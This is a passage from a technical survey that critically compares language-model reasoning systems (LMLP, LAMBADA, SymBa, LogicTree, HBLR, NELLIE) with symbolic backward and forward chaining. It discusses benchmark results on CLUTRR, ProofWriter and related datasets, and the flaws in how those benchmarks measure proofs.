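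6. This fact ends with Katherine, the person in the query, so the program stops. It would also stop if no fact started with the current person, or if it reached its limit on steps.

In symbols, if s is the current person, x₁ to x₁₀ are the model's sentences and T is the translation model, the next step is

f* = the fact f starting with s that has the highest cos(T(xᵢ), T(f)) for any i

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and smaller the more they diverge.

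The prompt contains the rule, the example and the query, but none of the facts, so it doesn't give the planning model the name of Joseph's brother, Henry. The model can generate a sensible relation, "brother", but has to make up the name. If the knowledge base lists only one brother for Joseph, the made-up name doesn't matter. If it lists two, Henry and Carl, the program picks the one whose name is closer to the made-up one. If it picks Carl and the knowledge base has no other facts about him, the proof fails.

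### How it differs from backward chaining

The workshop version overstates LMLP's resemblance to Prolog when it describes the method as "recovering Prolog's backward chaining algorithm". Prolog would return from Carl to Joseph and try Henry, while LMLP keeps every choice it makes. Prolog also applies its rules, whereas LMLP only shows the model a rule as a pattern, and the steps that follow need not match it. LMLP therefore amounts to a walk through the graph of facts, from the first person in the query towards the second, with the language model suggesting which edge to take.

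In LMLP, GPT-2 proposes steps, the program controls the search greedily, and the checker tests only that each fact is stored and linked to the previous one. Nothing tests whether the facts together imply the conclusion. In one published failure, for the query "Irene's father is Milton", LMLP found that Irene's grandfather is Jose, Jose's mother is Mary and Mary's husband is Milton. Each fact is in the knowledge base, and the path ends at Milton, but these facts would make Milton Irene's great-grandfather.

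The example proofs can also mislead the model. For CLUTRR, Zhang and colleagues took them from the dataset's own short stories and replaced the names with letters to obtain the rules. Under one such rule, B is E's father if E has a daughter A, A has a sister D, D has a brother C, and C's grandfather is B. This was true in the original story, but children have two grandfathers, so the same steps can lead to E's father-in-law. A Prolog program with this rule would derive false conclusions. The rule affects LMLP less directly because it is only a hint, but LMLP has no way to detect the mistake.

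### Results on longer stories

Zhang and colleagues built the CLUTRR-LP dataset from the CLUTRR stories. The example proofs came from stories with two to four facts and the queries from stories with five to ten. For each story length tested, the knowledge base held all the facts from stories of that length, between 222 and 304, and 5,210 facts from the shorter stories, which were useless for the queries.

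Five people judged whether each proof was plausible and led to the stated relation, and their verdicts were almost the same. The chain-of-thought baseline used GPT-3, which read the story in English and had to write a chain of relations before naming the relationship. The table gives the share of correct proofs for this baseline, LMLP, and three variants of LMLP with different prompts.

| Facts in story | Chain-of-thought | LMLP, query only | LMLP, random example | LMLP | LMLP, example before rule |
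|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 15% | 29% | 33% | 37% |
| 6 | 14% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| 7 | 10% | 20% | 23% | 26% | 37% |
| 8 | 15% | 22% | 31% | 36% | 36% |
| 9 | 9% | 19% | 16% | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 12% | 29% | 39% | 48% | 52% |
| Average | 13% | 20% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

LMLP averaged 33% and chain-of-thought 13%, so LMLP led by 20 points but still failed on about two thirds of the queries. The workshop version's headline claim is a difference of 25 points, which matches the result for the variant that puts the concrete example before the abstract rule. Zhang and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2024 version.

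The most surprising figure is LMLP's 48% success rate at ten facts, its highest. If every proof had as many steps as its story has facts, a 33% success rate at five steps would mean that the model got about 80% of individual steps right, and 48% at ten steps would mean about 93%. It is hard to see why the same small model would be so much more reliable at each step on longer problems.

A more likely explanation is that many proofs are much shorter than the stories. Zhang and colleagues print one such proof, for the question about Margaret and Charles that GPT-3 got wrong. LMLP proved that Margaret is Charles's aunt in two steps, using the facts that Charles's sister is Nadia and Nadia's aunt is Margaret. The second fact isn't stated in the story. Deriving it from the story takes six facts, through Nadia's father, his daughter Mabel, and Mabel's mother Ellen, who is Margaret's sister. The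 fact must have come from another story in the knowledge base. The scores at this length are all multiples of 1/122, which suggests 122 test stories of ten facts each. These stories contain only 304 distinct facts, so they must have many people and facts in common. Pooling them gives LMLP shortcuts that aren't available from a single story.

Pooling can also do harm because people in different families can share a first name. Zhang and colleagues note that William's brother is Steve in one story, while William's uncle is Steve in another. A path may pass from one William to the other undetected.

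### Where the gain comes from

The variants of LMLP suggest that about a third of its advantage over chain-of-thought needs no example. Given only the query, GPT-2 averaged 20%, seven points above GPT-3 with chain-of-thought. The model could rely only on what it had learned from ordinary text, so most of those seven points must come from the stored facts and the rule that each fact must start where the last one ended. A random example added seven more points, and an example with the right relation added a further six.

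An abstract rule without a concrete example did not help, averaging 19%. Choosing an example that starts with the same person as the query did no better, at 20%, because the person is a poor guide to which steps to take. A proof that James has a granddaughter is little help in proving that he has a niece. Language Planner, an earlier method for planning an agent's actions, retrieves the example whose wording is most similar to the query and does not require facts to link up. It averaged 14%, and in one case it proposed facts that did not mention the person in the query.

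The other dataset, Countries-LP, requires proofs of facts such as "Palau is in Oceania", which follows from Palau being in Micronesia and Micronesia being in Oceania. It had no ready-made example proofs, so Zhang and colleagues trained the conditional theorem prover from the previous section, used it to prove the training facts, and kept its best proofs as examples, between 705 and 924 for each of the three versions of the task. LMLP itself needs no training, but on Countries it depends on a prover trained for the purpose.

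LMLP averaged 75% across the three versions, compared with 32% for chain-of-thought. But it also averaged 75% with no example, and Language Planner averaged 76%. The examples seem to help only on the hardest version, S3, where LMLP scored 83% with them and 73% without. That gap may mean little. Nearly all the reported scores are multiples of 1/48, so each test is unlikely to have involved more than about fifty judgements, and a ten-point gap is about five of them. The tests use only two relations, *located in* and *neighbour of*, and the linking rule allows few mistakes.

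### Reaching the target is not a proof

For most of their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human judges with an automatic measure, which counts a proof as correct if its last fact ends with the person or place in the query. This measure accepts the path from Irene to her supposed father Milton. It also accepts an eight-step path that LMLP produced for the query "Kazakhstan is in Asia". In that path, Kazakhstan borders Kyrgyzstan, which borders Uzbekistan, and so on through Afghanistan, Tajikistan, China and India to Nepal, which is in Asia. The conclusion is true, but a chain of neighbours doesn't prove it, because a similar chain from Portugal to China would place Portugal in Asia.

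On CLUTRR-LP, the average success rate for a single try is 46% by the automatic measure and 33% according to human judges. If the settings were otherwise the same, more than a quarter of the paths that reached the target were not acceptable proofs.

When LMLP could try several different examples for each query and needed only one success, its automatic score on CLUTRR-LP rose to 75% with three tries, 81% with five and 99% with ten. On Countries it reached 100% with ten tries. Independent tries that each succeed 46% of the time would reach 84%, 95% and 99.8%, so repetition alone would produce roughly these results. They don't show that LMLP can tell a good proof from a bad one, and in practice someone would still have to choose among the ten attempts.

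The queries are also all true. LMLP receives both the relation and the target and looks for a path between them, so a false query about the same two people, such as "Joseph's mother is Katherine", could produce the same path and also count as a success. Neither measure covers this case. Chain-of-thought had a harder task because it had to name the relation itself, choosing from about twenty. Zhang and colleagues point out that they gave LMLP much smaller models and that the story in the chain-of-thought prompt contains clearer information than LMLP's rules. Both points are fair, but they don't make up for this difference, because LMLP has the answer in its prompt and is checking a claim rather than answering a question.

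LMLP is robust to irrelevant facts, but this result needs the same caution. Zhang and colleagues added up to 5,000 random facts to the knowledge base, so that more than 95% of its contents were irrelevant to the queries. Success fell but stayed above 38% by the automatic measure. The linking rule explains much of this, because it removes every fact that doesn't start with the current person before the model's sentence has any effect. Gontier and colleagues counted 272 names in their version of CLUTRR. If this knowledge base has about as many, 5,500 facts would leave around 20 candidates per step. The filter is purely symbolic, and a Prolog program that looks up facts by their first argument gets the same benefit.

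### The missing comparison with a prover

Zhang and colleagues criticise neural theorem provers for their heavy computation and hand-made templates, but neither the results nor the appendices compare LMLP with a symbolic or hybrid prover. They used the conditional theorem prover to generate their Countries examples, but no results table includes it. They also report no running times or measures of computation, only the hardware, four graphics cards with 10 gigabytes of memory each.

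A rough count suggests that LMLP takes a lot of computation. It samples ten sentences per step, so a ten-step proof takes 100 sentences and ten tries take 1,000. A breadth-first search, which visits everyone one fact away from the starting person, then everyone two facts away and so on, looks at each of the 5,500 facts at most once and finds a path whenever one exists. With ten tries, LMLP reached the target on every query from stories with five to nine facts, so a path existed for each of these queries, and breadth-first search would have scored 100% on the same measure without a language model.

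Finding a path is only part of a proof, but the rest is also easy to do symbolically. The rules of CLUTRR combine two relations into one. For example, a brother's sister is a sister. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) lists 92 of these rules. It presents DSR-LM, in which a language model reads the facts from the story and a logic program with learned rules draws the conclusions. Hanlin Zhang and Eric Xing worked on both DSR-LM and LMLP. The DSR-LM experiments include the conditional theorem prover as a baseline, which makes its absence from the LMLP experiments more noticeable.

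Results from other studies suggest how the comparison would have gone. On stories with ten facts, LMLP scored 48% and the conditional prover in the previous section scored 95%, even though LMLP received the relation in its prompt. The figures are not directly comparable, because the prover was trained on CLUTRR and had a separate, clean graph for each family, but the difference is large. More recent work suggests that little difficulty remains once the facts are in symbolic form. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a small trained network that correctly answers every CLUTRR question with five to ten facts when it receives the graph. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) applied composition rules to 2,307 questions that have only one possible answer under real kinship, and got 2,306 right.

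The remaining questions are ambiguous because the rules don't fit every family. The rules treat two children who share a parent as full siblings, though they may be half-siblings. Some labels in CLUTRR are therefore debatable, which limits the accuracy any system can reach on the full dataset.

### Later models on the same stories

CLUTRR remains hard for systems that have to read the stories, though chain-of-thought results have improved a great deal since GPT-3. In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting on 1,049 stories with two to ten facts. GPT-3.5 got 36% right, GPT-4o 58%, and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort 70%. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 73%, when asked only for the answer.

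Unlike LMLP, Path-of-Thoughts separates fact extraction, path search and reasoning. A language model extracts all the facts from the story in one call, and a depth-first search finds every path between the two people in the question. Then either the language model or a logic solver with hand-written rules combines the relations along each path. Each path yields its own answer, so one misread fact need not make every answer wrong. However, the scoring is generous because it counts a question as right if any of the answers matches the label.

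With GPT-4o, the version that uses the language model for the last stage scored 62%, and the version that uses the solver scored 68%. Without the path search, the first version dropped to 51%, so the search mainly helps by removing irrelevant facts from the prompt. With GPT-5 at medium effort, both versions scored 72%, no better than asking the model directly.

On StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning, the path search took less than a thousandth of a second per question. The total time per question was 3.4 seconds with the language model as reasoner, 2.1 seconds with the solver, and 3.0 seconds with chain-of-thought. The solver version also wrote less text, 56 tokens (word fragments) per question compared with 235 for chain-of-thought. The LMLP study doesn't report time or token use, but these figures suggest that replacing the search with a language model saves no time on problems of this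 size.

Letting a solver do the reasoning works well only if the language model extracts the facts accurately. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023), GPT-3 extracted the facts and a solver drew the conclusions, and together they answered 550 of 563 questions correctly on a CLUTRR variant called CLUTRR-S. One of the GPT-3 versions in that study, text-davinci-002, averaged 13% with chain-of-thought in the LMLP experiments, but the tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. When Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues ran the same solver-based method on the full set of longer stories, it scored 57% with GPT-4o and 44% with GPT-5.

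*Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) combines the two approaches and repairs LMLP's weakest point. The model first writes a complete chain of thought. A program then turns each derived step into a claim that two relations combine into a third, and looks the claim up in a table of rules. If the claim is wrong, the program corrects the step, discards everything after it, and has the model write the rest again. The rules come from the models' chains for stories with two facts, but Chen and Ma checked them against CLUTRR's rules and added any that were missing, so the table is effectively the same as CLUTRR's.

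They compared this with plain chain-of-thought and with a symbolic method in which the model extracts the facts and the program does the rest. The table shows the accuracy for the shortest and longest stories.

| Model | Facts in story | Chain-of-thought | Symbolic method | Repaired steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 (4 billion parameters) | 2–3 | 57% | 75% | 73% |
| Qwen-3.5 (4 billion parameters) | 8–10 | 19% | 47% | 62% |
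| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–3 | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8–10 | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2–3 | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8–10 | 60% | 70% | 75% |

The symbolic method and the repaired steps perform about equally well on short stories. The repaired steps do better on long ones, because the symbolic method needs every fact on the path and a single misreading can break it. The frontier models' chains of thought also scored about 30 points lower on the longest stories than on the shortest, so the difficulty with length that Gontier and colleagues saw in 2020 is smaller but remains.

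Chen and Ma also classified the errors. At most 2% of each model's errors were premises that the story does not support, like GPT-3's Nancy and Elizabeth. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75% to 78% of errors came from using a relation in the wrong direction, for example treating "Mildred is Gerald's daughter" as if it described Gerald. In the small models, the most common error was combining two relations into the wrong third one. LMLP replaces invented facts with stored ones, which was the right remedy for GPT-2 and GPT-3. But it never checks how the facts combine, the source of most of the later models' errors on these stories.

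## LAMBADA and SymBa: who runs the backward chaining

Unlike LMLP, LAMBADA and SymBa use rules as real premises, although both the rules and the facts are written in English. Both systems follow ordinary backward chaining and use a pretrained language model, with no further training, to handle the English. In LAMBADA, which Google researchers presented in 2022, a short program fixes the order of operations and the model carries out each one. The model does less in SymBa, where a logic-programming solver builds the proof and calls the model only when the solver has no fact or rule left to try.

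### LAMBADA: a model call for every operation

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) divides backward chaining into four modules. Each module is a prompt with a few worked examples, given to PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model.

- *Fact Check* picks the fact most relevant to the goal and decides whether it proves the goal, contradicts it or does neither. If it does neither, the module tries one more fact.
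- *Rule Selection* works out what each rule concludes, then picks the rules whose conclusion matches the goal. This replaces unification.
- *Goal Decomposition* turns the conditions of a chosen rule into subgoals.
- *Sign Agreement* compares the goal with the rule's conclusion to see whether both are positive or both negative. If they differ, proving the rule's conditions disproves the goal.

One of their examples comes from ParaRules, a version of ProofWriter that crowdworkers rewrote in freer English. Stripped of its phrasing, the problem is this:

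```
Fact 1  Bob is rough, cold and blue.
Fact 2  Eric is young, big and cold.
Fact 3  Fred is green and cold.
Fact 4  Harry is cold and nice.
```

Rule 1  Rough, cold people are blue.
Rule 2  Big, kind people are green.
Rule 3  Big, rough, cold people are red.
Rule 4  Round, cold people are rough.
Rule 5  Cold, young people are rough.
Rule 6  Big, red, young people are nice.

Goal    Eric is nice.
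```

1. Fact Check finds nothing that settles the goal. Rule Selection returns Rule 6, and Goal Decomposition produces three subgoals: Eric is big, Eric is red, Eric is young.
2. Fact Check proves that Eric is big from Fact 2. It finds no fact about red, so Rule Selection returns Rule 3, whose conditions are that Eric is big, rough and cold. The program has already stored the answer for "big" and does not call the model again.
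3. No fact makes Eric rough, but Rules 4 and 5 both could. The program tries the shorter sentence first, on the theory that short rules have fewer conditions. In the original wording that is Rule 4.
4. Rule 4 requires Eric to be round. No fact or rule yields that, so the program drops Rule 4 without checking its other condition.
5. Rule 5 requires Eric to be cold and young, and Fact 2 provides both. Eric is therefore rough, then red, then nice.

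Sign Agreement confirms each rule on this path. If Rule 6 had ended "is not nice", the same steps would have disproved the goal. The program also returns "unknown" when it reaches a maximum depth, and abandons a branch when a subgoal repeats one above it. The repetition check compares exact wording, so in a longer problem about a character called Dave, the program kept exploring a subgoal that was the negation of the original goal.

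### Why it needs fewer calls than forward reasoning

The main baseline in these experiments was Selection-Inference, which reasons forward. In each round, one prompt has a model pick some facts and a rule, a second has it draw a conclusion from them, and the program adds the conclusion to the facts. Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with Selection-Inference and chain-of-thought prompting on questions labelled proved, disproved or unknown (PrOntoQA has only two labels).

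| | Chain-of-thought | Selection-Inference | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, up to five levels | 50% | 46% | 72% |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 70% | 45% | 96% |
| ParaRules | 60% | not tested | 86% |

On the deepest ProofWriter questions, LAMBADA averaged 18.5 model calls and Selection-Inference 219. On one-level questions, the averages were 7.3 and 27.3. Part of the difference arises because a backward search ends when it has proved the goal or has no rules left, whereas Selection-Inference runs for a set number of rounds. Selection-Inference also wastes some of those rounds repeating conclusions. When it answered "unknown" on a five-level question although a proof existed, its five conclusions were all different only 29% of the time.

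Kazemi and colleagues attribute the rest to combinatorial search. In their example, there are seven facts about Anne and five rules that conclude someone is white, each with two conditions. There are 5 × 21 = 105 ways to choose one rule and two facts. A backward reasoner instead reads the five rules separately and checks at most eight distinct conditions.

This explains why a language model struggles to pick the right combination in one go, but it is not an argument against forward chaining itself. A symbolic forward chainer also takes one rule at a time and looks up its conditions. On the problem about Eric, it would derive four new facts (rough, blue, red and nice), three of which the proof uses. The figure of 219 calls therefore measures one particular way of having a model choose premises.

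LAMBADA makes many more model calls than chain-of-thought, which writes its answer in one pass, so the comparison between them is mainly about the quality of their proofs. On the five-level ProofWriter questions, Kazemi and colleagues read 50 proofs with the right final answer from each method. Of these, 94% of LAMBADA's proofs were correct, compared with 28% of chain-of-thought's. The usual fault was an invented fact or rule that led straight to the answer. Some of the right answers with faulty proofs come from a pattern in the questions. In 9.2% of the questions that need at least one rule, the goal is the same as some rule's conclusion, and 98.9% of those goals are true.

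Writing the chain of thought backwards, from goal to premises, gave answers about as good as writing it forwards but noticeably worse proofs, much as Gontier and colleagues had found with trained models. LAMBADA's advantage thus depends on the program that keeps track of the search.

LAMBADA still needs a strong language model. When Kazemi and colleagues tested each module alone, Rule Selection was the weakest. With PaLM 62B, Rule Selection and Fact Check, the two modules that compare a goal with a whole list of sentences, became much worse, while the other two held up. With PaLM 8B, all four deteriorated, some almost to the level of guessing. Even with the largest model, accuracy on ProofWriter falls from 98% on questions that need no rule to 72% on those that need proofs five levels deep.

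### What LAMBADA leaves out

*SymBa* (Lee and Hwang, 2024) compares LAMBADA with SLD resolution, the backward-chaining algorithm that Prolog is based on. The paper divides SLD resolution into four parts: search for a matching fact or rule, decomposition into subgoals, backtracking, and binding propagation, which carries a variable's value to every other place the variable occurs.

In their example, the facts are that Alan is young, Bob is young and Bob is round, and the rule is that if someone is young and round, Charlie is cold. To prove that Charlie is cold, Prolog first sets "someone" to Alan, finds no proof that Alan is round, backtracks and succeeds with Bob.

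Least-to-most prompting, in which a model splits a question into simpler ones and answers them in order, has no backtracking. If the first simpler question is whether Alan is young, the next is whether he is round. The answer is no, and the model never tries Bob, so it answers the original question incorrectly even though a valid proof exists.

LAMBADA does backtrack between rules, as it did between Rules 4 and 5. It passes values from a goal down to its subgoals, which is how "a person" became Eric. It cannot pass a value from one subgoal to the next, or back up to the goal. On Charlie's problem, it checks that someone is young (Alan) and that someone is round (Bob), and concludes that Charlie is cold. The conclusion is correct, but the proof is invalid.

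The same omission can produce false conclusions. In the family knowledge base from the first section, X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. If nothing requires Z to be the same person in both subgoals, a system can prove that Homer is Bart's grandfather, because Homer is the father of Bart and Marge is a parent of Bart. Prolog sets Z to Bart in the first subgoal, cannot prove that Bart is his own parent, and rejects the goal.

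Kazemi and colleagues tested LAMBADA only on deductive problems, which Lee and Hwang describe as free of such linking entities. Some ProofWriter rules, such as Charlie's, do have an unnamed "someone" in two conditions, but the omission has little effect on ProofWriter scores. But in a knowledge base of triples, almost every useful rule has a linking entity.

Lee and Hwang also identify a gap in how LAMBADA handles negation. Under the closed-world assumption, "Bob is not cold" is true if every rule that could make Bob cold fails, and a rule with two conditions fails if either one does. LAMBADA can only require that all of a rule's conditions hold, so it cannot express that one failed condition is enough. Kazemi and colleagues used the open-world version of ProofWriter, where the difficulty does not arise in this form.

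### SymBa: a solver that calls the model when it is stuck

SymBa's solver starts with an empty database. Suppose the text reads "Alan is young. Bob is round. All young people are cold", and the question is whether Alan is cold.

1. The solver tries to prove is(alan, cold) and fails, since it knows nothing.
2. The failure triggers a call to the model, which gets the goal and the text and looks for a sentence that could prove the goal. It finds "All young people are cold".
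3. In a separate call, the model translates this sentence into the rule is(X, cold) if is(X, young).
4. A program checks that the rule is well formed and that its conclusion unifies with the goal. It then adds the rule to the database.
5. The solver tries again, sets X to Alan and reaches the subgoal is(alan, young). It fails once more, and another round of calls supplies the fact that Alan is young.
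6. The proof goes through. Nobody has translated the sentence about Bob, because no goal required it.

In SymBa, the model only supplies a single fact or rule for a single goal, and the solver handles the unification, decomposition, variable values and backtracking. The current goal shows the model which names to use. When a model instead translates a whole problem into logic before passing it to a solver, it has no current goal and may choose two names for one concept.

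Lee and Hwang ran each method on the same samples with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The figures below are for GPT-4 Turbo. Here, CLUTRR is a true-or-false task with 39 family rules added to each story, and GSM8k consists of school arithmetic problems. To measure proof accuracy, Lee and Hwang checked the proofs for 30 correctly answered questions per test by hand. The last three rows are averages over 300 ProofWriter questions.

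| | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter accuracy | 70.5% | 71.5% | 69.7% | 79.8% |
| ParaRules accuracy | 60.5% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 79.2% |
| PrOntoQA accuracy | 96.8% | 87.5% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| CLUTRR accuracy | 84.5% | 81.5% | 73.8% | 84.3% |
| GSM8k accuracy | 94.2% | 60.6% | 0% | 63.8% |
| ProofWriter proof accuracy | not checked | 50% | 90% | 90% |
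| CLUTRR proof accuracy | not checked | 47% | 13% | 100% |
| Tokens per question | 675 | 4,953 | 22,085 | 2,934 |
| Cost per question | $0.03 | $0.16 | $0.74 | $0.09 |
| Time per question | 7 s | 14 s | 288 s | 14 s |

SymBa used about one seventh of LAMBADA's tokens and one twentieth of its time. Lee and Hwang did not count model calls, but the reason for the savings is clear enough. LAMBADA calls the model to match a goal with rules and to split it into subgoals, and each call has to wait for the previous one. In SymBa these operations take almost no tokens or time.

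LAMBADA scores zero on arithmetic because its design gives it no way to return intermediate values to the goal. When asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, it finds the 9 sprints and the 60 metres but cannot bring them back to the goal to multiply them. LAMBADA also cannot link people. It scored 73.8% on CLUTRR, where guessing would get 50%, but only 13% of its correct answers had valid proofs. When asked whether Danielle is Harry's niece, it established that Danielle is Dale's daughter and that Harry is Kenneth's brother, but neither fact connects Dale with Harry.

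SymBa did less well against chain-of-thought, a comparison Lee and Hwang put in an appendix. With GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought matched SymBa on PrOntoQA and CLUTRR and scored 30 points higher on GSM8k, at under a third of the cost. With the other two models, SymBa won on CLUTRR, by 18 points with Claude 3 Sonnet and 13.5 with Llama 3, but lost on GSM8k by more than 20. Lee and Hwang did not check whether the chains of thought were valid, and validity is where a solver should help most.

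SymBa's lead on ProofWriter also needs a closer look. GPT-4 Turbo's results split into three groups.

| ProofWriter questions | Number | LAMBADA | SymBa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof exists and involves negation | 97 | 4.7% | 72.2% |
| Proof exists without negation | 76 | 73.2% | 59.6% |
| No proof exists | 127 | 98.2% | 97.4% |

SymBa is ahead only where negation matters, and LAMBADA is ahead by 14 points on ordinary proofs. Much of LAMBADA's deficit arises because Lee and Hwang used the closed-world questions, and Kazemi and colleagues had not built LAMBADA for the closed-world assumption. The figures are also inconsistent, since LAMBADA's three scores average about 62% when weighted by the number of questions, but its score in the main results is 69.7%.

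### Reasoning forward again, and translating less

The later *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) returned to forward reasoning but removed the step in which a model chooses facts and a rule together. Its program starts from one fact and calls the model to find every rule that the fact satisfies at least in part. If a rule has a second condition, the program calls the model again to look for the missing fact. Every conclusion goes into a shared store, where other branches can use it, and a branch ends when it produces a repeated conclusion.

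The order of the search comes from a formula, with no model call. An ordinary grammar parser, spaCy, extracts the subjects and predicates of each sentence, and the program computes

overlap = 0.25 × (shared subject) + 0.25 × (shared predicate) + 0.5 × (shared subject–predicate pair)

where each bracket is 1 if the two sentences have that item in common and 0 otherwise. "Dave is hungry" and "If someone is hungry, they are uncomfortable" share only the predicate, so their overlap is 0.25. The program adds up a fact's overlap with all the rules and starts from the facts with the highest totals, giving priority to those about the same subject as the question. It orders the rules by their overlap with the question itself.

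On ProofWriter with GPT-4o, trying premises in random order took 47.0 model calls per question and produced a correct proof 91.7% of the time. When GPT-4o ranked the premises, the search took 30.6 calls, not counting the ranking calls, and reached 94.8%. With the formula, which is a few lines of arithmetic, the search took 23.5 calls and reached 97.0%. The formula relies on shared words, and He and Roy expect it to do worse on less regular text.

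With GPT-4o, LogicTree found correct proofs for 95.6% of questions across five test sets and LAMBADA for 81.6%, using about the same number of calls (20.3 and 21.5). He and Roy conclude that forward search suits language models better. They found that single inferences were more accurate in the forward direction, and suggest this is because models have seen more text that runs from premises to conclusions. They also point out that a forward conclusion can be used at once, whereas a backward subgoal establishes nothing until its whole branch succeeds.

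Another of their arguments doesn't hold for LAMBADA. If a goal requires Dave to be both blue and cold, with m rules for blue and n for cold, they count m × n paths for backward search. LAMBADA proves the two subgoals independently, so it tries at most m + n rules. The product arises only when the subgoals share a variable that has no value yet, a case LAMBADA cannot handle.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, reached the opposite conclusion about the direction of reasoning. Their method, HBLR, addresses a weakness of full translation into logic, which works on templated text but does much worse on freer writing. When GPT-4 translated every sentence and a solver did the reasoning, accuracy was 83% on ProofWriter but 43% on AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission test questions.

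HBLR therefore translates only sentences with an explicit logical form, which it finds using a set of patterns. The model translates these sentences, and a second prompt compares each formula with its original. If there is any doubt about a translation, the sentence stays in English. For example, a rule about taking an umbrella on rainy days becomes a formula, while a remark that rain is likely according to the forecast stays in English. On average, about 16% of the text stayed in English, and 37% did on AR-LSAT.

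The model then reasons backward over this mixture without a solver. It assumes the conclusion, works out what would have to hold for it, and repeats until it meets a premise that supports or contradicts the current hypothesis, or until it reaches a limit. A further prompt has the model look for faulty steps and rewrite them. The published algorithm keeps one current hypothesis at a time and has no stack of alternatives, so it lacks the backtracking that Lee and Hwang wanted.

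With GPT-4, HBLR scored 89.4% on ProofWriter, against 68.1% for chain-of-thought. Replacing its backward reasoning with forward reasoning lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on ProofWriter and by 5.7 on average over five test sets. Translating everything lowered the average by 4.7 points, and translating nothing lowered it by 7.2. HBLR's lead over chain-of-thought on ProofWriter shrank from 21 points to 6 with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model trained to reason at length.

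These results don't settle which direction is better, because each study also changed other things. LAMBADA beat a forward method that keeps repeating itself, but LogicTree, a forward method that stores its conclusions, beat LAMBADA. Without that shared store, LogicTree's proof accuracy on ProofWriter fell from 97.0% to 90.0%, losing more than half of its lead over LAMBADA, which scored 86.7%. HBLR compares the two directions most directly, but its forward version was a chain-of-thought prompt with no search. Remembering earlier results and choosing the rule and the fact separately seem to account for more of the gains than direction does.

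### What the solver took over

Even in LAMBADA, ordinary code runs the loop, so the model does not decide when to backtrack. In SymBa, the solver also takes over from the model the work of matching goals with rules, splitting goals into subgoals and handling the values of variables. To measure the effect of the algorithm, Lee and Hwang disabled parts of their solver and kept the prompts the same.

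| GPT-4 Turbo accuracy | ProofWriter | Birds-Electricity | CLUTRR | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solver | 79.8% | 94.4% | 84.3% | 63.8% |
| No backtracking | 76.3% | 82.9% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| No values passed between subgoals | 80.5% | 92.2% | 68.3% | 0% |

Birds-Electricity is a small companion set to ProofWriter. Passing values makes no difference on ProofWriter but adds 16 points on CLUTRR, which tests family relations. For a knowledge base of triples, the CLUTRR result is the relevant one, and it shows a clear gain from a solver that handles variables exactly.

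Most of the remaining errors come from what the model supplies. The system as a whole is complete only if the model finds every sentence the proof needs, although Lee and Hwang call the solver itself complete. On ProofWriter, the model retrieved the right rule about 92% of the time when the rule named a particular thing, but only 51% when it was general, like "if someone is red then they are round". That helps explain why LAMBADA, which reads the conclusions of all the rules before choosing, did better on ordinary proofs.

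Soundness is also conditional, because the symbolic check confirms that a new statement matches the goal but not that the text contains it. A model that has just read the goal tends to write the fact that would prove it. To counter this, Lee and Hwang included prompt examples in which the correct response is that nothing applies. Removing those examples from the search prompts cut accuracy on Birds-Electricity by 30 points. LMLP, by contrast, accepts only stored facts but never checks whether they imply the conclusion. With a store of triples, a program could make both checks by looking up each fact the model proposes before the solver uses it.

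The size of the knowledge base is another obstacle. LAMBADA and SymBa put the facts and rules into the prompt, which works for the 20 or so sentences of a ProofWriter problem. Lee and Hwang warn that backward chaining may need a lot of computation on large knowledge bases, where a goal can match many facts. Both systems also need someone to have written down every rule the proof requires, whereas NELLIE has a language model write the rules.

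## NELLIE: a language model writes the rules that the knowledge base lacks

Knowledge engineers wrote the rules of classical expert systems by hand after questioning specialists. The work was expensive and the resulting programs were brittle. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) keeps the backward chainer of such a system but not the handwritten rules. Its knowledge base is WorldTree, about 9,000 school-science facts in plain English. When the prover needs a rule, a language model writes one for the statement being proved. SymBa also calls a model for missing facts and rules, but the model only looks for them in the text of the problem.

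### Three rules about proving

NELLIE's Prolog program has three main rules, and none of them is about science. In simplified form, they are:

```
prove(H)  if  retrieve(H, F) and entails(F, H)

prove(H)  if  generate(H, F1, F2) and entails(F1 + F2, H)
              and prove(F1) and prove(F2)

prove(H)  if  retrieve(H, F1) and generate(H, F1, F2)
              and entails(F1 + F2, H) and prove(F2)
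```

H is the hypothesis, the sentence to prove. *Retrieve* finds stored facts whose vectors are close to H's. *Entails* is a set of trained classifiers that estimate whether one or two sentences give sufficient support for another, a relation called textual entailment. *Generate* calls a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model T5. Weir, Clark and Van Durme trained it on about 30,000 examples, each a statement with two sentences that support it.

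The first rule looks up the hypothesis in the corpus. The second breaks it into two new premises and tries to prove both. The third uses a stored fact as one premise and generates only the other. Two premises per step are enough, because a step with three premises can become two nested steps.

Each breakdown is in effect a single-use rule, "H if F1 and F2". A statement has many reasonable breakdowns, but few of them end in sentences in the corpus, so NELLIE steers the generator toward those that do. Of the 120 candidates it samples for each hypothesis, 40 start from a retrieved fact, 40 follow templates such as "___ is a kind of ___", which copy common sentence patterns in WorldTree, and 40 are unconstrained. About 100 remain after NELLIE removes duplicates.

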